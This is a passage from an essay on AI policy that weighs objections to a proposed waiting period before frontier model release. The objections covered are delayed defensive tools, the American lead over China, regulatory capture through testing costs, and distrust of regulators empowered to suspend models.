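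Slower development also delays tools for defence, and some security researchers made a similar complaint about the limits on Daybreak Blue. This objection is weaker against a rule that lets vetted defenders use a model first. OpenAI adds that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security.

Competition with China is probably the most common objection to waiting. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reports, and he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build the most powerful AI first. A rough calculation shows how much of that lead his waiting period might use. Suppose research goes twice as fast with a new model as with the old one. A 60-day wait then sets a company back 30 days, and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers don't wait, six 60-day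 waits or four 90-day waits would use it up. If each new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait sets the company back about five and a half days, and it would take more than 30 of those waits to use up the lead.

Amodei would respond by tightening chip export controls to slow China down as well, and by seeking a safety agreement with Beijing. Thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the objection isn't very strong. Neither can measure how quickly Chinese developers would catch up if they had to advance the frontier themselves instead of following others.

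Another objection is that the leading companies would benefit from the rules they propose. The Patriot Post's conservative commentary *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who stands to gain most, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, argues that large companies can afford the lawyers, help write the rules and then shut others out. Some people in the industry have the same worry about SAFA's effect on open-source developers.

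The newsletter writer saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and Anthropic had no lead to protect. This is reasonable evidence that he means what he says, but a rule proposed sincerely can still keep competitors out. If testing costs $20 million per model, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue to test one model, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to models above a high threshold, or by paying for the tests with public money. The threshold would protect a small company only until it built a frontier model, when it would face the full cost.

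Le Pogam also distrusts the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Altman has made a milder version of this point. According to SiliconANGLE, he worries that people frightened by the risks will want to give up a lot of liberty for safety. The suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic thought unjustified, gives the concern a concrete example. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit that power, but an appeal takes time, and a government that believes a model is dangerous will want to act before a court decides.
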